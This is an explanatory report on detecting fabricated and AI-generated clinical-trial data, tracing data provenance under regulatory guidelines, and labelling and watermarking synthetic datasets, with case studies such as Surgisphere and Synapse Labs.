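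Studies outside medicine have also found that people struggle to recognize AI-generated data. According to *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, an article on materials research, 250 scientists correctly distinguished real from AI-generated microscope images only 40% to 51% of the time. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) presents a collection of 1,173 AI-generated computer-science papers with made-up results tables, intended to help develop detection software. People found these papers difficult to distinguish from real ones.

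### Screening tools for published trials

A fabricated trial's data can remain in systematic reviews, which combine all the trials on a question, even after a journal retracts the trial. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that traced 1,330 retracted trials to 847 systematic reviews. In 16% of the affected analyses, the retracted trials changed whether the combined result was statistically significant. Only about 5% of reviews are corrected after a retraction.

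Reviewers therefore need to screen trials before using them. The main new tool is INSPECT-SR, a set of 21 checks developed with the backing of Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews. Its developers first asked specialists which warning signs they look for. *A survey of experts to identify methods to detect problematic studies* groups these signs into five areas: the results, the research team, how the team ran and oversaw the study, the text of the paper, and the patient-level data, if available. Cochrane recommends that reviewers use the tool before extracting a trial's data, so that they don't spend weeks on a trial they may have to discard.

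Screening can change a review's conclusion. Cochrane reviewers studying ivermectin for COVID-19 used a screening tool to check, among other things, whether researchers had registered each trial in advance and obtained ethical approval. They excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials, and the rest showed no clear reduction in deaths.

Software can automate some of the arithmetic. The GRIM test checks whether an average is possible. If 20 patients each rate their pain as a whole number, their average can be 3.25 or 3.30 but not 3.27, because the scores would have to add up to 65.4. The program Statcheck recalculates p-values. Mo and colleagues point out that neither will detect invented data if the fabricator does the sums correctly.

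In 2024, the FDA signed a three-year agreement with CluePoints to develop AI methods for overseeing ongoing trials. CluePoints' software compares a trial's centres with one another, so it offers little help with single-centre trials, where Bramley found the problems.

### False accusations

When fabrication is rare, even a good check can flag more honest trials than fabricated ones. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 trials are fabricated, and a check catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest trials. It will flag 18 fabricated trials and 49 honest ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged trials will be honest.

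A trial can also have a real fault that isn't fraud. PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, had baseline groups that were very unlikely to arise from random assignment (p < 10⁻²¹). The researchers had assigned some people in groups, such as households, instead of individually, but they had not invented anyone. They retracted the paper and published a corrected analysis. Some critics still distrusted it, but Carlisle treats the case as an error, not deceit.

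Expectations can affect the verdict too. Carlisle identified false data in nine of ten Egyptian spreadsheets and 27 of 56 Chinese ones, but in only two of 11 from Japan. He asks whether those differences are real or whether finding problems in one country's trials made him look harder at the next. He was also less willing to believe researchers who had already submitted a zombie trial. Such suspicion is a reasonable guide to where to look, but it could harm those researchers' innocent colleagues.

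Later summaries have made his results sound worse than they were. He called 26% of trials zombies, a category that included trials flawed through incompetence, but *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* and Mo and colleagues both describe these trials as fabricated.

*Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that published data can reveal errors, impossible values and patterns inconsistent with randomisation, but only an investigation can establish their cause. The same limit applies to favourable results from such checks. The article responded to a study of 167 trials of spine treatments that had found no sign of widespread fraud and suggested that readers could generally assume such trials were genuine.

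Investigations are often slow or never happen. Carlisle describes spending many fruitless hours trying to get universities, ethics committees and regulators to respond. About a third of the trials in which he found false data were published, mostly in other journals, and he considered 15 of these published trials zombies. Inquiries sometimes do get an answer, as in one case where the researchers explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

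### Why passing the checks proves little

All these checks compare a table with the usual patterns in real data, which generative models are trained to imitate. Sequential synthesis, for example, reuses real patients' values and preserves the links between columns, so the last digits and the correlations should both look normal. A generative adversarial network is trained against its own detector. Tables made in these ways will pass many of the same tests if somebody presents them as real patient records.

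The more often fabricated datasets pass the checks, the less a pass should reassure an editor. Suppose an editor thinks there is a 10% chance that a dataset is fabricated, and 95% of genuine datasets pass. If a third of fabricated datasets also pass, as in Taloni and colleagues' second experiment, a pass lowers the editor's estimate to about 4%. If fabricated datasets pass as often as genuine ones, the estimate stays at 10% no matter how many checks the editor runs.

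The checks are still worth running, because many fabricators are careless and a failed check can start an investigation. But *Scientific slop*, an October 2026 article on AI and genetic research, argues that detectives are at a disadvantage because plausible data is easy to make and slow to verify. Verification often requires the raw files, the instruments or the biological samples. At centre 2013, more realistic blood-pressure readings might have delayed suspicion for years, but they would not have changed the contents of the blood samples.

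## Tracing data back to its source

Provenance is the documented chain that connects a number to evidence outside the table, such as the blood samples at centre 2013. The chain for an observation leads back to the source data, the original record of what somebody saw or measured, while the chain for a generated value leads back to a program and its input data.

The main rules for tracing observations come from the ICH, which also wrote M15. Its guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), covers how companies and doctors run drug trials and keep the records. According to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), most of the guideline has applied in the EU since July 2025. An annex on data from outside a trial, including external controls, takes effect in January 2027.

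### From the clinic to the regulator's table

Suppose the blood-pressure company recruits a control arm of 100 people after all, and row 37 describes one of them, a 61-year-old woman. At her six-month visit, a nurse reads 149 on the monitor and writes it in the woman's clinic record. That entry is the source record. Under E6(R3), the investigator should define which documents count as source records, and where the clinic keeps them, before the trial starts. This makes it harder to pick a more convenient document later.

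The nurse then copies the reading into the company's electronic form. The form identifies the woman only by a code, which the clinic can match to her name. Each copy can introduce an error, so ICH wants trials to avoid unnecessary copying and to focus their checks on the most important data. In this case the nurse accidentally types 194.

The form's software keeps an audit trail, an automatic log of who entered or changed each value, when and, where it matters, why. For this reading, the log might look like this:

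| Time (UTC) | Who | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 09:14 | Nurse | Entered 194 | First entry |
| 12 May, 09:14 | Automatic check | Queried the value | 42 mmHg higher than at entry |
| 19 May, 13:40 | Nurse | Changed 194 to 149 | Swapped two digits; clinic record shows 149 |

The correction leaves the 194 visible. A data manager at the company could easily have guessed what had happened, but the company should not change a clinic's data unless the investigator has agreed in advance. Any correction also needs support from source records made around the time of the original entry. ICH tells companies not to keep exclusive control of the data, because they could then make changes that nobody else could detect. Each correction must name the person or computer system that made it, so an AI system could correct a reading under these rules if it were named.

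Before the final analysis, the company locks the database, which means it restricts editing. In a blinded trial, it does this before anyone reveals who received the drug. Otherwise, a data manager who knew that row 37 belonged to a control patient might leave the 194 in place because it made the drug look better. Changes after unblinding should be exceptional. The investigator has to authorise them, and the company has to disclose them in the trial report.

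Finally, a statistician's program subtracts 149 from 152 and records a fall of 3 mmHg. The company should be able to trace each result to the program that produced it, and each calculated value, including imputed ones, to the data behind it. The European Medicines Agency's 2023 *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* lists imputation among the kinds of processing that need controls.

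### The ALCOA principles

Regulators want records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, which they abbreviate as ALCOA. The EMA's longer version, ALCOA++, adds five attributes. The woman's reading could fail each of these ten requirements in a different way.

| Attribute | How the 149 could fail |
|---|---|
| Attributable | Nobody knows which nurse took the reading |
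| Legible | The handwritten number could be 149 or 144 |
| Contemporaneous | The nurse wrote it down from memory that evening |
| Original | The clinic kept a typed copy and threw away the note |
| Accurate | The cuff was too small, so the monitor read too high |
| Complete | The nurse took three readings and recorded only the lowest |
| Consistent | The note dates the visit to May and the form to June |
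| Enduring | The monitor's paper printout has faded |
| Available when needed | The clinic has closed and nobody can open its files |
| Traceable | Someone replaced the 194 without leaving a record of it |

Most of these failures would be invisible in the final table, and only one concerns whether the number is right. A generated 149 can't be an original record of a woman's blood pressure, because nobody took the reading. It could still be legible, consistent and enduring, and even attributable if the company names the program that produced it.

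### How an inspector checks a row

An inspector follows the chain in reverse, starting from the fall of 3 mmHg. The inspector finds the two readings behind it, asks the clinic to match the code to a patient, and compares the form with the clinic's own record. If they differ, the audit trail should show why. Under E6(R3), the company's contracts should give inspectors direct access to source records, including its contractors' records. The EMA wants inspectors to have full, read-only access to computer systems.

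Inspectors rarely have time to check every row. If somebody had invented five of the 100 control patients, an inspector who picked 20 rows at random would have a 68% chance of including at least one invented patient. Raising the chance to 95% would take 45 rows. Inspectors can improve their odds by choosing rows that statistical checks have already flagged.

A clinic note with a reading of 149 doesn't prove that the visit took place, since someone who invents a reading can also invent the note. The inspector can look for records made by other people or machines, such as the appointment list, the pharmacy's log and the readings in the monitor's memory. A forger would have to make all of these agree. Time stamps also help, because the log will show if a nurse wrote six months of notes in one afternoon.

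In September 2026, the leaders of the FDA's drug, biologics, device and cancer centres wrote in *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (2026) that the agency must be able to validate clinical data before using them, and that inspections abroad, especially unannounced ones, are harder and more expensive. *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, reports that the agency plans more of these inspections, including for phase 1 trials, usually the first tests of a drug in people.

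### Surgisphere: no access to the data

Surgisphere, a small American company, said it held records on COVID-19 patients from hospitals around the world. In 2020, two leading journals published studies that used the company's data. The study in *The Lancet* examined hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine as treatments, and the one in the *New England Journal of Medicine* examined whether common blood-pressure drugs affected patients.

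CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study* reported that more than 100 clinicians and scientists signed an open letter questioning the *Lancet* study and asking for independent validation. Surgisphere's founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors. With his consent, the other three commissioned an outside review to find out where the database had come from. Their retraction notice, *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020), says that Surgisphere refused to give the reviewers the full dataset, its contracts with clients or the full report of an earlier audit. The journals retracted the *Lancet* study and a second paper in *NEJM*, as the American College of Cardiology's *Retraction of Two Published Studies Related to COVID-19 From Lancet, NEJM* (2020) records.

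The failed review left three of the authors unable to show that Surgisphere's patients were real, though it did not establish that the company had invented them. Because the study might change how doctors treat a deadly disease, this doubt was enough reason to retract it. Hospitals have legitimate reasons to keep records confidential, but a company can arrange for a reviewer to examine them on the hospital's premises, or for the hospitals to confirm what they supplied. A researcher who joins such a study should make sure one of these checks is arranged before publication, while it is still possible to withdraw.

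### Synapse Labs: identical blood levels

Synapse Labs, a contract research company in Pune, India, ran bioequivalence studies of generic drugs. In these studies, volunteers take the generic and the original drug, and a laboratory measures the level of each in their blood at intervals over several hours. If the levels are similar, the maker of the generic does not have to repeat the original trials.

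Spanish inspectors examined Synapse's work remotely. In more than 20 studies from 2013 to 2018, they found pairs of volunteers whose blood levels followed overlapping curves, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2024). One would expect this pattern if somebody had copied one volunteer's results and presented them as another's. The inspectors also found that Synapse lacked proper control over its computer systems and had not clearly established which documents were its source records. Synapse accepted most of the findings and could not rule out deliberate misrepresentation.

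The drug companies defended their studies by pointing out that several European regulators and the FDA had inspected Synapse before and found it compliant. Their own re-analyses had found overlapping curves in only two studies. They also suggested that volunteers of the same race, or from the same family, might process a drug at similar rates.

The EMA's committee rejected all of this. It said that relatives' metabolism could not be similar enough to produce exactly the same blood levels over time. This is surely right, since even one person tested twice would rarely give identical results. The committee also reasoned that a quality system that had missed these problems could have missed others. Earlier inspections offered little reassurance, because inspectors can overlook serious violations. The committee therefore distrusted even studies in which Synapse had done only the clinical or only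 the laboratory work.

The review covered more than 400 medicines, according to *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs*. The committee recommended suspending most of them, and the European Commission made the decision binding in May 2024. The European Medicines Agency's *Synapse* page reports no evidence that any of the medicines was harmful or ineffective. To lift a suspension, a company has to supply bioequivalence data from elsewhere. Countries could delay a suspension for up to two years if patients critically needed the medicine.

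This is severe for companies whose own studies may have been sound, but a generic drug's approval rests on blood levels from a few dozen people. If nobody can tell which of those levels a laboratory actually measured, the regulator has no other evidence that the tablet works like the original.

### The FDA's action against device-testing laboratories

Medical device makers often pay outside laboratories to test whether a material harms living tissue. In February 2024, the FDA published *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions*, which reminded device makers to verify such results themselves. That September, the FDA sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link and SDWH, about poor oversight and violations of animal care rules.

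The FDA took stronger action in 2025. It determined that both laboratories had in several instances copied results from another study or created false or otherwise invalid data. The FDA will reject data from every study conducted at either laboratory until that laboratory deals with the problem, according to the agency's *Notifications on Data Integrity*. Bloomberg Law's *FDA’s Device Center Rejects Data From Two Facilities in China* (2025) reported the action in May. By June 2026 the FDA had acted against three firms, according to Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026).

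The agency explained in its *Notification of Data Integrity* that it caught Mid-Link through data analysis. *Medical Device Notification Warns of Continued Data Integrity Concerns* (Lenz, 2025) describes an FDA letter about identical data in reports of cytotoxicity tests, which measure whether a material kills cells. Copying is easy to spot once somebody compares the reports, but each device maker saw only its own. A laboratory that used a generative model to write new results for each customer would leave no duplicates. A device maker would then have to ask for the instrument files and photographs of the cells, or send some samples to a second laboratory.

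### What to record about a synthetic table

A generated table needs a chain of its own, which leads back to the real training data and the program. No regulator has a standard form for this, but the record should contain enough for a stranger to make the table again. For a table that the blood-pressure company uses to test its software, it might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Testing the analysis program; not evidence about the drug |
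| Training data | 100 untreated registry patients, extracted 2 March 2026; fingerprint 7c1e…40b9 |
| Right to use them | Registry agreement 118, which permits synthetic tables for software testing |
| Software | Sequential synthesis program, version 1.8.2, with a list of the libraries it uses |
| Settings | Column order: sex, age, entry reading, six-month reading; smallest group 5 |
| Random seed | 20371 |
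| Run | 9 March 2026, by the company's data manager; first and only run |
| Filters | Generated 1,023 rows; removed 23 that exactly matched a real patient |
| Output | 1,000 rows; fingerprint e09a…5d72 |

The provenance record should state how the data may be used, because a hospital's permission to analyse its patient records may not extend to training a generative model on them. The permission may also cover testing software but not supporting a drug application.

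The company has to list its filters because they can change the result. Removing exact copies of real patients protects privacy. But if the company also removed every generated control whose blood pressure fell by more than 20 mmHg, calling them unrealistic, the drug would look better.

A random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. Reusing a seed reproduces the same table, but changing it produces a different one, so a company can try many seeds and keep the table it likes best. Suppose it tries 100 seeds, each producing a table of 100 controls. If individual changes in blood pressure have a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, the tables' averages will have a standard deviation of 1.2 mmHg. The most favourable table will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations from the middle, which adds about 3 mmHg to the drug's apparent benefit. The company should choose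 the seed in advance and log every run, including those it discards.

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a standard formula calculates from the whole file. If someone changes a single 149 to 148, the code will be completely different. But that person could also calculate a new fingerprint and put it in the record. The fingerprint is much more useful if the company deposits it with the regulator or another independent body as soon as it creates the file.

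### The regeneration test

With this record, a reviewer can rerun the program on the same training data with the same settings and seed, apply the filters and compare the fingerprints. If the fingerprints match, the documented process produces this exact table. An employee who typed the rows by hand would have no program to provide, and editing even a few generated rows afterwards would change the fingerprint.

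A mismatch can have an innocent explanation. A newer version of a software library may use random numbers in a different order, and some processors add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding. Reviewers can allow for small differences by comparing the tables cell by cell. Commercial language models are a bigger problem because the provider may withdraw the version the company used. The company should keep every output, since nobody could reproduce it after that.

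The training data may also be confidential. The hospital that holds them could let the reviewer run the test on its computers, or run the test itself and report the fingerprint.

The test shows only that the process ran as described, not that the output is accurate. If the program reads blank cells as a blood pressure of zero, it will make the same mistake every time, and the fingerprints will still match. A model that is wrong by 5 mmHg also passes, as does a table from a good generator trained on invented patients. To catch invented patients, an inspector has to trace the training data to clinic notes in the usual way. The company still has to validate the model against real patients for its context of use, and the reviewer can use the regeneration test to confirm that the validated model produced the table.

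### Language models that read patients' notes

The two chains meet when a language model extracts trial data from patients' notes. The woman in row 37 and her visit are real, but the model produced the 149 in the table when asked what the nurse wrote. If the note gives no reading, the model may supply a plausible one. The invented number then appears in a real patient's record, among values that an inspector can confirm.

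The EMA's 2023 guideline covers AI for tasks such as recruiting participants and clarifying data, but leaves any AI-specific requirements to a possible later annex. Under one of its general rules, companies should not fill in form fields automatically unless the software derives the value from data already entered, as with body surface area, and users can't edit it. A tool that suggests 149 and asks the nurse to click "accept" seems to break this rule, although the guideline allows validated transfers of data between systems. The rule makes sense here because a busy nurse is more likely to approve a believable number than to look it up.

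To find an invented value later, the company needs to keep:

- the note exactly as the model received it
- the passage from which the model took the value
- the model's version, instructions and settings
- the model's original answer, before anyone edited it
- the name of whoever checked the answer, and any change that person made

The audit trail should also show that the model supplied the value. If the log names only the nurse who clicked "accept", an inspector will have no reason to suspect that a model was involved.

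With the passage on file, simple software can check that it appears in the note and contains the number 149. This catches outright inventions, but not cases where the model picks the wrong 149, such as last year's reading or one that the patient's husband mentioned about himself. To catch those, a person has to read the passage in context, at least for the values that decide the trial's result.

A proper test of such a tool includes notes that lack the answer. Suppose 12 of 100 patients missed their six-month visit. A developer who tests the model only on the other 88 notes might find no errors, even though the model invents a reading for each of the missing 12. If those patients' blood pressure really averaged 150 mmHg and the model writes 140 for each, the group's average comes out 1.2 mmHg too low. If side effects kept 24 of 100 patients away in the treated group and only 12 of 100 in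 the control group, the invented readings would lower the two averages by 2.4 and 1.2 mmHg, making the drug's benefit look 1.2 mmHg larger than it is.

The number of notes matters as well. If a tester checks *n* randomly chosen values and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about

$$p = \frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. After 300 faultless values, the model could still be wrong 1% of the time, or in ten of every 1,000 readings. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 faultless values, and the company would have to test again whenever it changed the model or its instructions.

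Summaries are harder to check than single values because one sentence may combine several notes and leave out an important fact. So the clinic has to keep the original notes and treat the summary as a guide to them.

When software listens to a consultation and writes the note, there may be no earlier document to keep. The EMA counts audio files among possible source documents, but it does not require clinics to keep unprocessed data when the processing is built into the system and somebody can validate it. A clinic might reasonably conclude that it can delete the recording. If it does, and the software wrote 149 when the nurse said 159, an inspector tracing the data back to the note would find that every record agreed. For readings that decide a trial's result, the clinic should keep the recording or have the nurse enter the number by hand.

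## Labelling synthetic data in submissions, datasets and publications

The company keeps the record that lets a reviewer regenerate a synthetic table, and most people who open the table will never see that record. They need a short label attached to the data itself. Without one, someone who finds the blood-pressure company's 1,000 generated controls in a shared folder a year later could easily mistake them for registry patients.

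### What a label needs to contain

The words "synthetic data" alone are not enough, because people also use "synthetic" for external control arms made up of real patients. A reader needs to know which records or values are synthetic, what produced them, which data the program learned from, and which uses somebody has tested. The label should also list the tempting uses that nobody has tested. For the 1,000 controls, which the company made to test its analysis software, it might read:

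| Item | Label |
|---|---|
| Synthetic content | All 1,000 rows and every column; no row describes a real person |
| Method | Sequential synthesis with decision trees, March 2026 |
| Source | 100 untreated patients from a registry |
| Tested for | Running the analysis program without errors |
| Not tested for | Estimating the drug's effect, comparing subgroups, training prediction models |
| Statistical warning | Holds no more information than the 100 source patients; standard errors based on 1,000 will be too small |
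| Known gaps | Only four source patients were over 75 |
| Full record | With the company's data manager; file fingerprint e09a…5d72 |

The statistical warning may prevent the most damage, because an analyst who mistook these rows for 1,000 patients would get far too many false positives.

A single label for the whole file works only if everything in it is synthetic. If a company adds 900 generated controls to 100 real ones, each row needs its own label. In a table of digital twins, the predicted reading needs a label but the patient's age does not. In a table with some imputed values, each imputed cell needs one.

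Trial statisticians already use a column called DTYPE to identify values they derived in a special way, such as by carrying a patient's last reading forward to a missed visit. The column is part of the format for analysis tables from the Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium, whose formats the FDA requires for most trial data. A similar code could identify generated rows. Someone who copies rows into another spreadsheet will usually copy the column too, but is less likely to copy a cover page.

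### Who has to disclose synthetic data now

Most leading medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Since January 2024, authors following these recommendations have had to disclose their use of AI-assisted technologies, and to describe in the methods section any use for collecting data, analysing data or making figures. A researcher who had a chatbot write control patients would clearly have to report it. But the rule covers the use of AI tools, not the origin of the data, so a researcher who used a physiological simulation might reasonably decide that the rule did not apply.

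Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a paper should contain. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers trials of treatments that involve AI, so it does not cover a drug trial with generated control patients. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers prediction models and includes an item on the source of the data used to build and test the model, which, if answered fully, would disclose that a dataset was synthetic.

Synthetic health data has no established reporting checklist. According to *Synthetic data can benefit medical research* (2025), Randi Foraker of the University of Missouri and colleagues suggested in July 2025 that researchers and publishers develop reporting standards for it, alongside the existing ones for sharing data and code. These standards could sensibly start with the tests of fidelity, utility and privacy that Baschet and colleagues want from cardiology studies.

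In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI devices to describe where their training and test data came from and to keep the two sets separate. Under the draft, a manufacturer that trained its program on synthetic mammograms would have to disclose this. If it doesn't, the agency can ask questions or refuse the application, and knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime.

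Technical standards can provide a field for labelling synthetic data, but they rarely require its use. DICOM, the format hospitals use to store scans, has an optional yes-or-no field named "Synthetic Data". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has adopted DICOM as ISO 12052. Converting a scan to an ordinary image file removes the field. IEEE 2801, an engineering body's 2022 recommended practice for managing medical AI datasets, is voluntary.

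| Rule | Who discloses | To whom | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE recommendations | Authors | Editors and readers | Rejection, correction or retraction |
| CONSORT-AI and TRIPOD+AI | Authors | Editors and readers | None, unless a journal enforces the checklist |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Manufacturer | FDA | Refusal; prosecution for knowingly false statements |
| DICOM field | Whoever creates the file | Anyone who inspects the file | None |
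| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Provider of the AI system | Anyone who checks the output with a detector | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, the provider of a generative AI system must ensure that its synthetic audio, images, video and text are marked in a machine-readable format and can be detected as artificially generated or manipulated. The provider is usually the developer, not the researcher who uses the system. But a company that develops a generator for its own use and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider.

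The duty to mark generated content has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments in *AI Act Documents* gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that grace period has just ended. Nobody has to mark content generated before August.

It is less clear whether a table of patient values counts as text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define text to include "numbers arranged in a particular sequence" that people can read and interpret. A table of 1,000 ages and blood pressures seems to fit, although the guidelines don't mention such tables. They do mention digital twins of people, which need a mark if AI generated them in one of the four forms.

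Several exceptions could apply to the blood-pressure company:

- A short sequence of numbers needs no mark, so a model that returns only "149" is exempt.
- Output that passes from one machine to another, without any person seeing it, is exempt.
- Strictly technical output is exempt if only a limited, predefined group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organisations will see it, and safeguards keep it there. The 1,000 controls might qualify while the company uses them to test software, but not once it sends them to a regulator.

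Article 50 also covers only AI systems, so it doesn't apply to an employee who types in a 149, and it probably doesn't apply to a program that solves fixed equations for the heart and blood vessels. Either could produce the same row 37 without any duty under the article to mark it.

The Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with their outputs. A university that builds a generator only for its own studies therefore doesn't have to mark the tables it produces. The provider of a commercial chatbot can't claim the exclusion just because some of its customers are scientists. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the duty to mark outputs applies again if they serve any other purpose. Using generated controls to win approval for a drug looks like another purpose, so a cautious company would mark them. The guidelines don't cover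 this case and aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Even where the duty applies, the mark can be invisible. Under a separate duty in Article 50(4), organisations that use AI systems must label some content visibly, but this is unlikely to help readers of medical journals. Article 50(4) covers deepfakes, which can only be images, audio or video, and text that informs the public about matters of public interest, such as public health. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives academic peer review as an example of human review. A peer-reviewed paper could therefore print a generated table without a visible label and still comply.

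A synthetic mammogram could be a deepfake if its audience would mistake it for a real one. Radiologists reading a case report would expect its images to come from a real patient, but researchers who download a collection of simulated images would not.

### How watermarks work and how they disappear

Providers may use watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proofs, logs or fingerprints, alone or together. Metadata, like the DICOM field, is stored beside the content and is easy to lose. A fingerprint stops matching after a single edit. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the values themselves.

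For example, the program that generates the blood-pressure table could store a secret key. For each row, it would combine the key with the patient's sex, age and entry reading in a formula that returns "even" or "odd", each about half the time. If the six-month reading didn't match that result, the program would move it up or down by 1 mmHg at random, so a 149 that should be even might become 148 or 150. This would barely affect an analysis. If the standard deviation of the changes in blood pressure were 12 mmHg, it would rise to 12.02 mmHg.

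All 1,000 readings now match the formula, whereas only about 500 would match in a table of real patients. Someone with the key can count the matches, *k*, among *n* rows and calculate how far the count is from chance, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{k - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

Some ordinary operations leave this watermark intact, while others erase it.

| What someone does to the table | Rows | Expected matches | *z* |
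|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the rows | 1,000 | 1,000 | 31.6 |
| Keeps only 100 rows | 100 | 100 | 10.0 |
| Mixes 100 of the rows with 900 real patients | 1,000 | 550 | 3.2 |
| Rounds the six-month readings to the nearest 10 | 1,000 | About 500 | About 0 |
| Trains a new generator on the table and uses its output | 1,000 | About 500 | About 0 |

Deleting the age column would also defeat the detector, because the formula uses each patient's age. People may make any of these changes without trying to hide anything. Someone who wants to remove the watermark can do so without the key by changing a random half of the readings by 1 mmHg, which barely alters the drug's apparent effect.

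This watermark also cannot identify an individual synthetic row, since half of all real rows match it by chance. It can show that a table contains generated records, but readers still need a column that marks which ones. A program could embed a stronger signal by adjusting more columns or making larger changes, but this would distort the data more.

Images have far more room for a watermark. A simple method makes each pixel one unit brighter or darker according to a secret pattern of +1s and −1s. The detector subtracts the image's average brightness, multiplies each pixel by the pattern and averages the results. That average should be close to 0 for an unmarked image and 1 for a marked one. If the image has a million pixels and their brightness has a standard deviation of 40 units, the average would have a standard deviation of only about 40/√1,000,000, or 0.04. A marked image's average would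 therefore be about 25 of these smaller standard deviations above 0.

However, developers often shrink scans before training an AI program. If they average each block of 4 by 4 pixels into one, most of the +1s and −1s cancel out. Even a detector that allows for the shrinking would then find a signal of only about 1.6 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Cropping misaligns the pattern with the detector's copy, and JPEG compression tends to discard faint detail.

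Developers can design watermarks to survive such changes, but they have less freedom with medical images than with ordinary photographs. A strong watermark could, for example, hide or imitate the tiny calcium deposits in a mammogram. The European Commission expects marks to withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks as far as is technically feasible.

### Definitions, honour statements and "synthetic trust"

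David Resnik, Mohammad Hosseini and three colleagues proposed other measures in *PNAS* in March 2025. Resnik, a bioethicist at the US environmental health institute NIEHS, discussed them in an interview with the institute, *Synthetic data created by generative AI poses ethical challenges* (2025). He distinguished accidental misuse, in which somebody mistakes synthetic data for real data, from deliberate fraud.

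A watermark mainly helps prevent accidental misuse of synthetic data, and Resnik doubted that it would be enough even for that. Journals and databases clearly mark most retracted papers, yet scientists often still cite them because they miss the notice or ignore it. A watermark that readers can see only with special software seems even easier to miss.

Resnik also wanted journals, funders or universities to issue guidelines that start with a definition of synthetic data and its acceptable uses. The definition matters because one limited to AI-generated data would let a company leave the output of a physiological simulation unlabelled. A labelling rule should therefore cover generated values whatever method produced them.

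He also suggested that scientists could sign an honour code certifying that all the data they publish are real. Honest researchers who impute missing readings couldn't sign this if they took it literally. A better statement would be "Every value without a synthetic label comes from an observation, and I can identify its source record." Researchers who signed it could use synthetic data openly while making a specific claim about the rest of their data.

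In Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026), Hosseini argued that the definition of research misconduct should be changed to make clear that a person can commit it while using a generative AI tool. His main concern was plagiarism that the user doesn't notice. With that change, a data manager whose chatbot filled in blank cells could not blame the software, but an institution would still have to decide whether the manager had been reckless.

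Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025), in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, focus more on synthetic records used to train medical AI. They define synthetic trust as unwarranted confidence in models trained on such records, based on the assumption that generated data preserve the clinical validity and diversity of real populations. In one of their examples, 1,000 synthetic records could inspire false confidence if they were generated from only ten Native American people.

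Under one proposal, developers would disclose the generation method, the limits on any added noise, the gaps in the data and the ratio of synthetic to real records. They would also be required to disclose the algorithm, its parameters and its source code. During development, a "synthetic fragility index" would check whether the generated data have lost variety, for instance by counting the unique values in each column. Developers would also measure how much the model's performance drops on real patients. Once a hospital uses the model, its software would flag predictions that rely on synthetic features for more than half of their weight.

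Koul and colleagues also give example limits for acceptable data: a divergence from the real distributions of at most 10%, a drop in sensitivity of at most 5% in under-represented groups, and a re-identification risk of at most 1%. A regulator could enforce these limits more easily than a general call for quality. But Koul and colleagues don't explain why 10% is the right limit for divergence, and whether a dataset meets it depends on which measure of divergence the developer chooses.

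The variety checks have a more serious gap, because they compare generated records only with the real records behind them. A table generated from ten people could pass by reproducing all of their variety, yet miss most of the variation in their community. The disclosed ratio of 10 real people to 1,000 synthetic ones would be a much better warning, and reporting it takes almost no effort. Testing the model on real patients from that community would be better still, if the developer can recruit enough of them.

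### Do labels bind only the honest?

One objection to labelling is that someone who invents patients won't label them as synthetic. *Open Science at the generative AI turn* warns that people could share synthetic datasets openly without proper labels, and that paper mills, which sell fake papers, could attach fabricated data to them. Resnik accepts that deliberate misuse is much harder to deal with than accidental misuse.

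Requiring researchers to label synthetic data can make dishonesty easier to punish. Misconduct under the HHS rule depends partly on accepted practice, so without a labelling standard, an accused researcher can argue that colleagues often leave synthetic rows unlabelled. That defence is much weaker once a journal or funder adopts a clear rule.

American criminal law also treats lying and staying silent differently. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court overturned an official's convictions for concealing facts because no specific rule had required the official to disclose them. A company that describes generated rows as "registry data" has made a false statement whether or not a rule requires it to label synthetic data. Such a rule would strengthen a prosecutor's case for concealment against a company that submits the rows without comment.

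But someone still has to show that the rows are synthetic, and a good generator can produce rows that pass the statistical checks. A labelling duty works better when whoever submits an unlabelled value also promises that a source record exists, as in the revised honour statement above. An inspector can then ask for the clinic note behind row 37 without having to prove that a generator produced the 149. If the company can't produce the note or explain its absence, it has broken the rule. A determined forger could invent the note too, but that takes more work and leaves more evidence to find.

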